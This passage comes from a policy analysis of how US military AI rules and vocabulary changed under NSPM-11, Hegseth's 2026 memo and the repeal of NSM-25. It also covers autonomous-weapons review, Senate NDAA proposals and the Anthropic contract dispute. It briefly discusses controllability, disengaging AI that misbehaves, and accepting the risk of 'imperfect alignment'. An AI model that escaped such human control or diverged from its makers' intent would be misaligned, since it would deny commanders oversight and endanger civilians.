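Trump's preferred term is "chain of command", which appears four times. He defined it as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. The term does refer to people, but it concerns their authority rather than their judgment. A colonel could send a swarm of drones against a port with full authority to give the order, and answer for it afterward, without having any real idea which ships the swarm would sink. The chain of command would still be intact.

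The memorandum's passage on accountability is also narrow. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but not attacks. Trump also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict a system that troops depend on, so some of the chain-of-command language may have been written to prevent AI companies, rather than machines, from overruling commanders.

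The closest term in NSPM-11 to the older standard is "controllability", which Trump defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is a real technical requirement, and it brings back a word that the Pentagon had been removing from its weapons policy. But the definition doesn't require a person to do the monitoring. The directive is clearer because it defines an operator as a person. Scharre welcomes that definition, remarking that there is "no need to worry about bots controlling bots".

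### The update Trump ordered

Three months after the September 3 deadline, no updated directive is public, so the 2023 text stands and there is nothing yet to compare it with. Hegseth may have signed a new edition without releasing it, since NSPM-11 doesn't require publication.

Trump gave Hegseth little guidance on what to write in the update. It has to respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's four policy headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Nothing under those headings conflicts with the human judgment standard. Hegseth could keep the standard, define it more precisely or drop it, and still claim to have followed the order.

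Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons and because the directive's current edition was written to adapt to new technology. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

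The annual review that Trump ordered partly answers Rounds. It is also a large change for a directive that previously went more than ten years with one light revision. A review need not lead to a new edition, but if it often does, small edits could add up without much notice. In that case, it would help to compare each edition with the 2023 text as well as with the previous year's.

Counting uses of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is not a reliable way to track changes in the policy. Hegseth could keep all five uses and still change the policy a great deal by exempting more weapons from senior review, widening the definition of a specific target group, or removing the limits on time and area. If he instead replaced the phrase with a stricter and more specific rule, the count would fall to zero.

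### What Congress has proposed

Senator Ruben Gallego, who had written to Hegseth about the update, told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would move too fast, and that if AI takes people out of decisions to kill, "it's easier for you to go to war". His fear is reasonable, but he assumes that current policy keeps people in those decisions, when the 2023 edition already lets autonomous weapons that pass review select targets themselves.

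The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. It would also bar the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing.

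The Senate provision's ban on planning attacks without human judgment, as NOTUS describes it, would extend the phrase to software that only recommends targets or drafts a plan of attack. The directive doesn't govern that software because it applies only to weapons.

The committee also tried to specify what the phrase means for autonomous weapons. Liang lists the features these weapons would need, and most have a partial equivalent in the directive.

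| Senate committee's requirement | Nearest rule in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Allow supervision by human operators | Supervision is a condition of some exemptions from review, not a general rule |
| Include ways to intervene or end an attack | Clear procedures to switch functions off; AI that operators can disengage if it misbehaves |
| Include fail-safes that enable manual control | No explicit equivalent |
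| Give controllers adequate monitoring data | "Transparent feedback on system status" |
| Keep records of target selection data and logic | Auditable technology and data sources, with no explicit duty to keep records |
| Comply with law, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Much the same |

The Senate language departs most from the directive on supervision. The directive permits autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise once they are active, provided they pass review. The Senate language would require every such weapon to "allow" for supervision, which could be difficult for a missile or drone meant to keep fighting after it loses contact. A weapon could still meet that requirement with a working link to an operator who isn't watching.

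NOTUS says that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would look like, while Liang says that the committee sought to elaborate on it. Both descriptions are fair. The list specifies what the machine must be able to do and what information people must receive. But the senators, much as the Pentagon had, left open the hard parts of defining "appropriate", which are how much time a person must have to think and how much that person must know about a target.

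The committee would also write the existing review process into law. Although Horowitz was calm about the directive, he told NOTUS that legislation on the human role in using force is "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the provisions, argued that current law is not keeping up with AI.

The Senate bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. The House version, H.R. 8800, has gone to the floor, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to include robust guardrails in the final act. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Senate's wording will become law. Until it does, the human judgment standard for autonomous weapons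 rests on a directive that Hegseth has been ordered to rewrite.

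## "Responsible AI": a term kept, redefined and partly replaced

Since 2020, the first of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI has been that personnel should "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", which resembles the human judgment standard for weapons. The principles cover office software as well as weapons, and until 2025 officials called the effort to apply them "Responsible AI". Unlike "escalation", this term was well established in the Pentagon's AI documents before Trump returned to office, so it is a better test of whether his officials changed the department's vocabulary.

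### The five principles and the 2022 pathway

The principles date from Trump's first term. In 2018, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose a set. The board spent 15 months consulting experts and sent its proposals to Secretary Mark Esper in October 2019. The department adopted a revised version on February 24, 2020, according to ASME's *Pentagon Adopts Ethical Artificial Intelligence Principles*, an article from a society of mechanical engineers. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) defines them roughly as follows:

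- **Responsible:** personnel use judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
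- **Governable:** the department designs AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that a system that misbehaves can be disengaged or deactivated.

Officials had already softened some of the board's wording. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2019) listed the original proposals, in which "human beings" would remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its use. The board also wanted the department to "avoid" bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons". The adopted version omits outcomes and harm to persons, and replaces "avoid" with "minimize". These changes came within about four months, under one administration.

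The officials who announced the principles did not expect them to slow anyone down. Shanahan, who then ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the country that "successfully implements AI principles will lead in AI for many years".

The Pentagon's five AI principles had only short definitions, which didn't give program managers enough guidance, so the Pentagon wrote a plan for applying them. Hicks signed the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* in June 2022, according to *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The plan covers six areas: governance, troops' trust in their systems, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements, work with outside partners, and the workforce. It assigns each task to an office, and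 the CDAO coordinates the work. The senior officers who approve requirements for new weapons are supposed to build the principles into those requirements.

The Department of Defense's 2023 adoption strategy put Responsible AI at the top of its "AI Hierarchy of Needs" pyramid, above good data and useful analytics. It defined the term as an approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI that follows the principles "while delivering better, faster insights". The older meaning therefore included performance as well as restraint.

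Some of the principles' wording was later used in a rule for national security agencies in general. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied NSM-25, barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they rigorously tested the system "within the AI systems' well-defined uses" and had trained staff oversee the estimates with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Those phrases come almost directly from the "reliable" and "responsible" principles. The rule ended when Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its framework. A search for "Responsible AI" would miss the rule's removal because the rule never used the phrase.

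### How often the term appears

The phrase "responsible AI", capitalized or not, appears seven times in the 2023 strategy, or 0.9 times per 1,000 words, excluding one title that spells out "Artificial Intelligence". It appears once in Hegseth's January 2026 memo, or 0.4 times per 1,000 words. At the 2023 rate, a text as long as the memo would contain about two uses, and the simple Poisson model gives a 40% chance of one or none. The count is therefore no evidence of a change in frequency, but Hegseth did give the phrase a new meaning, in a paragraph that uses it as a heading.

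The same search works badly on the presidential memoranda. Its three hits in NSM-25 are ordinary uses of the adjective, in phrases such as "responsible AI adoption", not references to the Pentagon's program, and it has no hits in NSPM-11. A better measure is how often "responsible" and "responsibly" describe a standard of conduct, leaving out uses that only say who is in charge. By hand count, NSM-25 has 21 of these in about 10,500 words, including two in the title of the Political Declaration. NSPM-11 has two in about 2,700 words; at NSM-25's rate, it would have five or six. If the rate had not changed, the Poisson chance of two or fewer would be around 9%, or higher if the word clusters. This suggests that the language has changed but does not establish it.

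### Hegseth's new definition

The Department of War memo discusses the term under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI' at the DoW - Out with Utopian Idealism ...". Next to "Utopian Idealism", the quotation marks around "Responsible AI" look like a way to distance the department from the term, though they could simply mark it as needing explanation. Defense One wrote that the strategy "casts suspicion on the concept of AI responsibility".

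Hegseth began the paragraph by forbidding the use of models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". Tuning is further training that adjusts a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. He then said the department must have models free from "usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. Such constraints are a company's rules about what customers may not do with its product. To meet these demands, he gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion in buying AI, and told the acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into contracts.

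The redefinition changes who has to be responsible. The 2020 principles place duties on the Pentagon, in phrases such as "DoD personnel will" and "the department will". Hegseth's paragraph places demands on AI companies and on the officials who buy from them. Vendors could learn a good deal from it about what the Pentagon wants, but it gives commanders no guidance on how carefully to use AI.

Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth gave a somewhat broader definition that also covers how people use AI. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. The Pentagon must already follow the law, so the reference to it adds no new limit. The 2020 principles included standards that the law may not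 require, such as care, an understanding of the technology and auditable documentation.

In the same speech, Hegseth said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", and grouped it with diversity programs and social justice. The 2020 definition of "equitable" is about unintended bias, which can be purely technical, and does not mention race, sex or diversity. For example, a program trained mostly on pictures of one country's trucks might mistake another country's trucks for rocket launchers, a problem that testing a chatbot for political slant would not reveal.

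Hegseth's reading of "equitable" has some basis. The word suggests fairness between groups, and the 2024 framework told agencies to check whether a model's accuracy varied "across demographic groups". He could have dropped the application to demographic groups and kept the rule against unintended bias, but in the memo he mentioned neither unintended bias nor the word "equitable".

Hegseth also did not mention the traceable, reliable or governable principles in the memo, or in the parts of the speech that Lopez quotes. Since January 2026, a Pentagon official who promises "responsible AI" might mean the five principles, Hegseth's definition or a mix of both, so the term is harder to track than if he had deleted it. Anyone coding later documents needs to record which meaning fits each passage, and to use "cannot determine" when neither clearly fits.

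### "Responsibly accelerate" and the four assurance terms

Trump's NSPM-11 states that the United States "can and will responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare. Biden's NSM-25 had used very similar language, calling for "responsible speed" and telling agencies to "accelerate responsible AI adoption".

Trump's "responsibly" adds little, though. He used it in the opening statement of purpose, but when he turned to policy he wrote only that his administration "will accelerate" AI. His other use of the word concerns waivers that let agencies keep contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated the memorandum's policies. EPIC says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy, a phrase that would also fairly describe "responsibly accelerate."

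It would be less fair to the memorandum's section on assurance, which lists four qualities that AI systems must have. Trump defined each of them:

- **Reliability** means performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- **Robustness** means keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
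- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

A later term replaces an earlier one only if it serves at least some of the same purposes. The table compares the 2020 principles with the nearest wording in NSPM-11.

| 2020 principle | Nearest wording in NSPM-11 | What NSPM-11 leaves out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for rights and privacy obligations | Judgment and care | Partial substitute |
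| Equitable | Ban on embedding "ideological bias" | Unintended bias | No successor |
| Traceable | Training on AI's capabilities and limitations | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Mostly lost |
| Reliable | Reliability, with orders on testing | Safety; explicit, well-defined uses | Near equivalent |
| Governable | Controllability | Any mention of switching a system off | Near equivalent |
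| None | Robustness | | New as a principle, but already a research goal in NSM-25 |
| None | Steerability | | New |

"Governable" and "controllable" are the closest pair, since both are about noticing that a system is going wrong and responding. The older definition, of "governable", is more exact because it mentions disengagement and deactivation. "Corrective action as needed" presumably includes switching a system off, but it could also mean issuing a software patch a week later.

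Reliability is also close to its 2020 counterpart, and Trump backed it with orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the Pentagon, the NSA director and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to develop standardized testing methods and write a joint strategy on AI risk. Both deadlines fell on October 3, 2026. The main difference is safety, which the 2020 principle expressly covered. The word "safety" does not appear in NSPM-11, but it appears about ten times in section 4 of NSM-25, which covers the government's own use of AI. The new risk strategy is supposed to set baseline practices for AI security, which Trump defined as protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A targeting program could have all three and still mistake an ambulance for an army truck. Reliability tests should catch that error if the people who write the requirements include ambulances.

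Robustness is stricter than the 2020 principles in one respect. Under those principles, testing covers a system only within its defined uses, but a robust system also has to cope with conditions its designers did not intend, such as smoke, jamming or repainted enemy tanks. The idea predates 2026, since Biden had ordered research on the "security, robustness, and reliability" of AI.

Steerability has no counterpart in the 2020 principles. The term suits large language models, whose developers can change their behavior through further training or standing instructions. Steerability doesn't require good objectives, so a highly steerable model would follow a careless officer's instructions as closely as a careful one's. It also makes ideological tuning possible. Trump wanted the government to be able to shape a model's behavior, and Hegseth objected to some of the ways companies had already done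 so.

Nothing replaced the "equitable" principle, although the word "bias" appears in both memoranda. Biden's memorandum listed "discrimination and bias" among the risks of AI and named algorithmic bias, along with inaccurate outputs, as a known way for AI to fail. Trump's prohibited AI that embeds "ideological bias". Counting uses of "bias" would not show this change in meaning.

The "traceable" principle also remains only in part. Trump ordered a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI can and cannot do, which covers part of the old requirement that personnel understand the technology. But NSPM-11 does not require auditable methods or data sources. Directive 3000.09 still requires them for weapons, so the gap mainly affects other software, including programs that recommend targets.

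Biden had already used the phrase "chain of command", which replaces part of the "responsible" principle. He wanted the military to use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Trump wrote of an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", without the words "responsible" or "human". Biden also warned that operators who did not understand AI might be unable to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a concern that NSPM-11 does not repeat.

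Trump's four terms all describe machines. The two principles with close equivalents in NSPM-11, reliable and governable, also concern how a system performs and whether people can stop it. The other three depend more on what Pentagon staff do, such as using judgment or keeping auditable records, and NSPM-11 keeps them only in part or not at all.

### Speed, dominance, lethality and barriers

The table gives hand counts for the two matched pairs, with rates per 1,000 words in parentheses.

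| Term | 2023 adoption strategy | January 2026 memo | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accelerate" and variants | 9 (1.2) | 24 (10.6) | 7 (0.7) | 4 (1.5) |
| "Speed" | 10 (1.3) | 4 (1.8) | 3 (0.3) | 0 |
| "Dominance" | 0 | 6 (2.7) | 0 | 0 |
| "Lethal" or "lethality" | 0 | 2 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| "Barrier" | 4 (0.5) | 2 (0.9) | 1 (0.1) | 1 (0.4) |
| "Blocker" | 1 (0.1) | 3 (1.3) | 0 | 0 |
| "Ethics" or "ethical" | 5 (0.6) | 0 | 2 (0.2) | 0 |

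The biggest change is in "accelerate", which Hegseth used about nine times as often as the 2023 strategy did. Names and headings, such as "Joint Acceleration Reserve" and "Acceleration Expectations", account for some of the difference, but it would still be large without them. The rate also roughly doubled between NSM-25 and NSPM-11, although the numbers are small. Two of the seven uses in NSM-25 are about threats, including the danger that AI could accelerate the development of biological weapons.

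"Speed" is a poor marker of the shift. The word's rate of use rose only slightly in Hegseth's memo, and Trump did not use it at all in NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal was still right that Trump put speed of adoption first, because he ordered "rapid deployment" and wanted frontier models available "without delay". An analyst who searched only for "speed" could wrongly conclude that the Biden memorandum put more emphasis on fast adoption than NSPM-11 did.

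"Dominance" and "lethality" are new to the Pentagon pair, but it is mainly Hegseth who uses them. Five of his six uses of "dominance" are in the slogan "Military AI Dominance", and the sixth is in a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders. Neither word appears in NSPM-11.

Hicks's 2023 strategy aimed to clear away barriers before Hegseth did, and even used the word "blockers" once, in a passage on hiring. It said that consensus and collaboration were critical to dealing with policy barriers and promised to approach reform "with speed and responsibility", whereas Hegseth set up a board that can waive rules.

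The missing references to ethics are harder to interpret. Hegseth's memo has none, as Defense One noted, but even at the 2023 rate, a text of that length would lack the words about a quarter of the time under the Poisson model. He probably left them out on purpose, but the better evidence for that is his heading, "Out with Utopian Idealism."

These comparisons also compare a public booklet with an order to subordinates, which is likely to emphasize deadlines more. That could explain part of the rise in "accelerate", but it's a less convincing explanation for "dominance".

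### When delay becomes the danger

Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". Nearly all the risk vocabulary in the Biden documents refers to things AI might do wrong, rather than to the danger of adopting it too slowly.

Biden's officials worried about delay too. In NSM-25, Biden warned that without "responsible speed" the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". The 2023 strategy ends by warning that the department "cannot afford to wait", and encourages contracting staff to "embrace risk and learn by doing". Hegseth added a ranking that applies to every kind of AI.

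The 2024 framework had required officials to make the same comparison for each use. Before using AI for a high-impact purpose, an agency had to set out the expected benefits and potential risks. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks", the agency was not supposed to use the system. Hegseth also used the verb "outweigh", but he announced the result before any particular use was assessed.

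There is a reasonable argument for his position. Commercial models improve so quickly that a year of approvals can leave troops with an obsolete tool while an enemy uses a current one. When a soldier dies because better software was still awaiting approval, nobody holds an inquiry, so officials may well give too little weight to the harm caused by delay. For a program that drafts supply requests, the ranking is probably right.

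The ranking is much harder to defend for a program that helps choose targets, where a mistake could kill civilians or start an exchange of fire that nobody wanted. It may also be wrong by its own standard if early failures make troops distrust AI and stop using it. The 2023 strategy had called for gathering feedback from users and testers partly to give people "justified confidence" in their systems. Hegseth offered no evidence for the ranking and made no exception for weapons.

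The order that follows the sentence reinforces the ranking. Hegseth told the CDAO to set measures of "deployment velocity" for his seven projects and report on them monthly, but he did not ask for any measure of alignment. A project leader whose monthly report covers only speed has an obvious reason to fix delays before alignment problems.

In the speech Lopez reported, Hegseth also said barriers to testing, contracting and sharing data were "now treated as operational risks", and he called data hoarding "a national security risk". Adding the transcript to the corpus would raise the count of "risk", even though these passages argue for fewer checks.

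Trump's memorandum is in tension with Hegseth's ranking of risks if "imperfect alignment" means AI that does not do what its makers intend. Five months after Hegseth accepted the risk of imperfect alignment, Trump required AI systems to be steerable and controllable and ordered the Pentagon to bring its policies into line with his memorandum. If Hegseth meant only that offices might fail to coordinate, the two texts do not conflict.

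### The Air Force's vocabulary

The Department of the Air Force strategy of April 2026 follows Hegseth's vocabulary closely. It doesn't contain the phrase "responsible AI", although its listed guidance includes the 2023 strategy that put Responsible AI at the top of the pyramid. It uses "responsible" only to mean being in charge. The strategy tells the people who run each mission area that their "primary responsibility is to deliver capability at speed".

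It has its own guiding principles: "Meeting the Mission", "Mission-Driven Agility" and "Foundational Readiness". Under the first, the Air Force will favor vendors whose models it can use for any lawful purpose. The third calls for secure systems with "robust fallback mechanisms". This partly overlaps with the old "governable" principle, but the aim is to keep missions going when something fails rather than to stop a system that is behaving badly.

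"Lawful" has partly replaced "responsible". In 2023, the Pentagon promised "lawful and ethical behavior". The Air Force now promises to develop and deploy AI "in a rapid and lawful manner". Hegseth's spoken definition similarly relied on the law.

The strategy keeps some of the older vocabulary. It says AI staff need to be aware of "the operational risks of unintended bias in data and algorithms". This is close to the "equitable" principle, but it presents bias as a threat to the mission instead of an ethical concern. It also suggests that the technical problem still matters to people who build these systems, whatever term their leaders use.

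The passage on testing mixes old and new terms. Testers should assess safety and make sure "trustworthiness and objectivity" suit the risk of the mission. They should also produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". The Biden White House often used "safety" and "trustworthiness", while "objectivity" comes from Hegseth's memo.

In March 2026, a web page for the Department of the Air Force's chief information officer still listed the 2022 pathway and the 2024 framework. The page was probably just out of date. It omitted Hegseth's strategy, labeled the pathway a 2021 memo, and credited the White House's framework to the Treasury Department.

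## What a missing word can mean, and when it changes a rule

The Air Force web page was right to list the 2024 framework, which was still in force in March 2026. Hegseth's January strategy had left out most of the framework's vocabulary, but the rules still applied. Trump ended the framework in June, referring to it only as "associated guidance". Someone checking only for missing terms would have thought the rules had changed in January and might have missed their end in June.

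### Five explanations for an absent term

A term may be missing from a new document because it was never common, the document is of a different kind, the subject moved to another document, a synonym replaced the term, or officials dropped the policy. The absence is consistent with all five explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Evidence that would help settle it | Likely example |
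|---|---|---|---|
| Never common | Older texts on the same subject rarely use the term | Counts from several matched older texts | "Escalation" in AI policy |
| Different kind of document | Current texts of the older kind still use it | A new text with the same form and purpose | "Strategic stability", absent from the AI memo but present in the 2026 defense strategy |
| Moved elsewhere | Another text covers the same duty | A cross-reference, or the other text itself | Weapons rules, which NSPM-11 leaves to Directive 3000.09 |
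| Synonym | The new term gives the same people the same duty | Definitions and sense coding | "Governable" and "controllability" |
| Policy dropped | The duty ends and the work it required stops | A rescission, a closed office or a stated reason | The framework's limits on reading emotions with AI |

The framework supports the view that "escalation" was never common in AI policy. The White House used the word three times in that document, always to mean passing a matter to a higher level.

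The claim that a missing duty has moved to a classified annex deserves weight only if public evidence supports it, because an annex could contain almost anything. The public text of Hegseth's memo suggests the opposite. He wrote that the annex outlines "special initiatives" that the department will accelerate, which sounds like a list of projects rather than precautions.

More than one explanation can apply to the same missing term. For example, Trump dropped the framework's rule about human control of nuclear weapons, but the commitment behind it remained in other texts.

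A stated reason is good evidence that officials meant to drop something. In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House called NSM-25 "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". (The words that Horowitz attributed to the memorandum come from this fact sheet.) But this reason covers NSM-25 as a whole, and it is hard to believe that anyone in the White House considered human control of nuclear weapons an ideological mandate.

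### Silence and repeal

A strategy that leaves out a duty does not cancel it. Hegseth's memo never mentions the senior review of autonomous weapons, but a program manager who began developing one the next day still needed that review, because Directive 3000.09 requires it. By contrast, when the president signs a rescission, the older text loses its force that day, even if every official involved still agrees with what it required.

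NSPM-11 does not mention human judgment, so the standard in the directive stands until Hegseth issues the update that Trump ordered. Trump also used NSPM-11 to rescind NSM-25, which ended the orders in NSM-25.

The reach of "associated guidance" is less clear. It must cover the framework, which Biden's officials wrote to carry out NSM-25. It may not cover the guidance that departments were supposed to write for their own staff by April 2025. In the White House text of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to update "all relevant policies and guidance" once the new government-wide policy is out, which suggests that some of their own rules remain until then. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles are older than NSM-25 and do not depend on it.

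### What fell with NSM-25

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI in national security systems. The table shows what still limits each of them.

| Prohibited in 2024 | What remains |
|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely for exercising their legal rights | The Constitution; NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | The Constitution; NSPM-11's ban on censorship |
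| Unlawfully disadvantaging people because of race, sex, religion or similar traits | Existing law |
| Detecting people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Inferring religion, race, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | The law of war; no equivalent in NSPM-11 |
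| Making final decisions on immigration status | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Circulating intelligence based solely on AI without a clear warning | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Removing humans from decisions on nuclear use | Section 1638 and the May 2026 report to the NPT conference |

The first three rows mostly describe conduct that was already illegal, so losing those prohibitions makes little formal difference. Losing the prohibitions that went beyond existing law matters more. For example, an intelligence agency could probably circulate a report written entirely by a chatbot without breaking any statute, but the framework required it to warn readers.

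Agencies also no longer had to follow a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. These practices had required an agency to weigh benefits against risks, test the system in realistic conditions before using it, and give staff a way to report unsafe uses. Where practicable, the agency also had to get an evaluation from people who had not helped build the system.

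The reporting duties came partly from the framework and partly from the White House (2024) text of NSM-25 itself:

- Agencies had to list their high-impact uses every year for the national security adviser.
- Chief AI officers could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days.
- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year.
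- Departments had to publish any categories that they added to the prohibited and high-impact lists.
- Privacy and civil liberties officers had to report on AI oversight at least once a year, publicly where secrecy allowed.
- Seven departments and agencies had to tell the president each year how they had carried out NSM-25.
- The Commerce and Energy departments had to send the president yearly reports on tests of advanced AI models.

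It is unclear how many of these reports were filed. Agencies had until late April 2025 to adopt the safeguards, and the first reports to the president were due that July, so most of the work fell to an administration that had no enthusiasm for it. Some oversight continues because it is required by statute. Privacy officers still have to report under a 2007 law, for example, although the framework's instruction to include AI waivers is gone.

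Trump ordered a replacement policy by September 3, 2026, but it is unclear whether officials have issued it. Biden had required the framework to be public, but Trump did not require this of its replacement. Congress may restore part of what was lost. Liang notes that the Senate committee's draft defense bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

NSPM-11 adds one reporting duty. If an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, the agency's head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. Officials under Trump need a waiver to keep buying from a company that does not conform, whereas under Biden they needed one to use high-impact AI without the required safeguards.

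### Orders that turn wording into rules

Hegseth told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to make sure "all existing AI policy guidance" aligns with his January 2026 memo. This could turn a change of vocabulary into a change of rules across the department. But he set no deadline, although the other two orders in the same paragraph each have one. The CDAO can presumably rewrite its own guidance, but probably not Directive 3000.09, which a different office drew up and the deputy secretary approved. It is unclear which documents the CDAO has changed.

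The Barrier Removal Board is potentially more powerful, because it can suspend a rule without changing its text. Lopez reports that Hegseth announced three days after the memo that he had established a "barrier removal SWAT team" with this authority. Hegseth never listed the "non-statutory requirements" it may waive, and the phrase is broad enough to include the senior review of autonomous weapons. However, the directive has its own waiver procedure, which the deputy secretary controls, and lawyers usually read a specific rule as overriding a general power. The board could not set aside the Constitution or a treaty, even though neither is a statute.

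No waiver by the board seems to have become public. Biden's officials had asked for recorded reasons and a published count for waivers under the framework, but in the Department of War memo, Hegseth asked the board for neither. Comparing published texts therefore cannot show what the board does.

"Any lawful use" language changes who can set limits. A vendor that accepts the clause gives up the limits in its usage policy, which leaves the Pentagon bound only by law and its own policies. The Pentagon can rewrite those policies by itself, but it needs the vendor's agreement to change a contract term. Holland & Knight expected the clause to create tension with companies' safety guardrails and suggested that some companies might need separate products for the military. Hegseth set a deadline of July 8, 2026 for putting the clause into contracts, but it is unclear whether the department met it.

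NSPM-11 backs up such demands by requiring agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can do so "for default", meaning that the company broke the contract, or "for convenience", which lets the government leave a contract that the company has honored. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is plausible, but the policies never mention usage limits. The closest is a rule that no company may have the capability to "prevent use of" a system that troops depend on. A remote off switch clearly gives a company that capability, but a contract clause alone may not. It is unclear whether any agency has used the termination provision.

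The newest rules concern ideology. On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders templates for buying large language models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, wording for requests for bids, and wording for contracts. Compliance with the underlying principles is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. It would be sensible under any administration to require, as the principles do, that models answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty" where the evidence is incomplete.

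Tenaglia's guidance implements an executive order that Trump issued in July 2025, six months before the January memo. The guidance overlaps with Hegseth's new definition of Responsible AI, but the memo should not be credited with producing it. Harper does not mention "any lawful use" language in the guidance.

| Provision | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescission of NSM-25 and its framework | Immediate | Done |
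| New policy on AI in national security systems | September 3, 2026 | Unclear |
| Alignment of existing Pentagon guidance | None | Unclear |
| Barrier Removal Board | None | Set up, according to Hegseth; its waivers are unknown |
| "Any lawful use" in AI contracts | July 8, 2026 | Demanded in negotiations; extent unclear |
| Benchmarks for model objectivity | April 9, 2026 | Unclear |
| Ending contracts with nonconforming companies | None | No known use |
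| Procurement guidance on ideological neutrality | None known | Issued October 20, 2026 |

### The Anthropic dispute

The clearest case in which contract wording had consequences involves Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its usage policy for Pentagon work prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. The dispute was entirely about what the contract allowed.

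The Pentagon had accepted both limits, and while they were in place it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, it told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If Amodei was right about surveillance, a promise to stay within the law would be a weak substitute for the clause. On weapons, Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review.

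On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for vendors whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

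In an April order, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the "impetus for the determination" was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses in its contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reprints the order.

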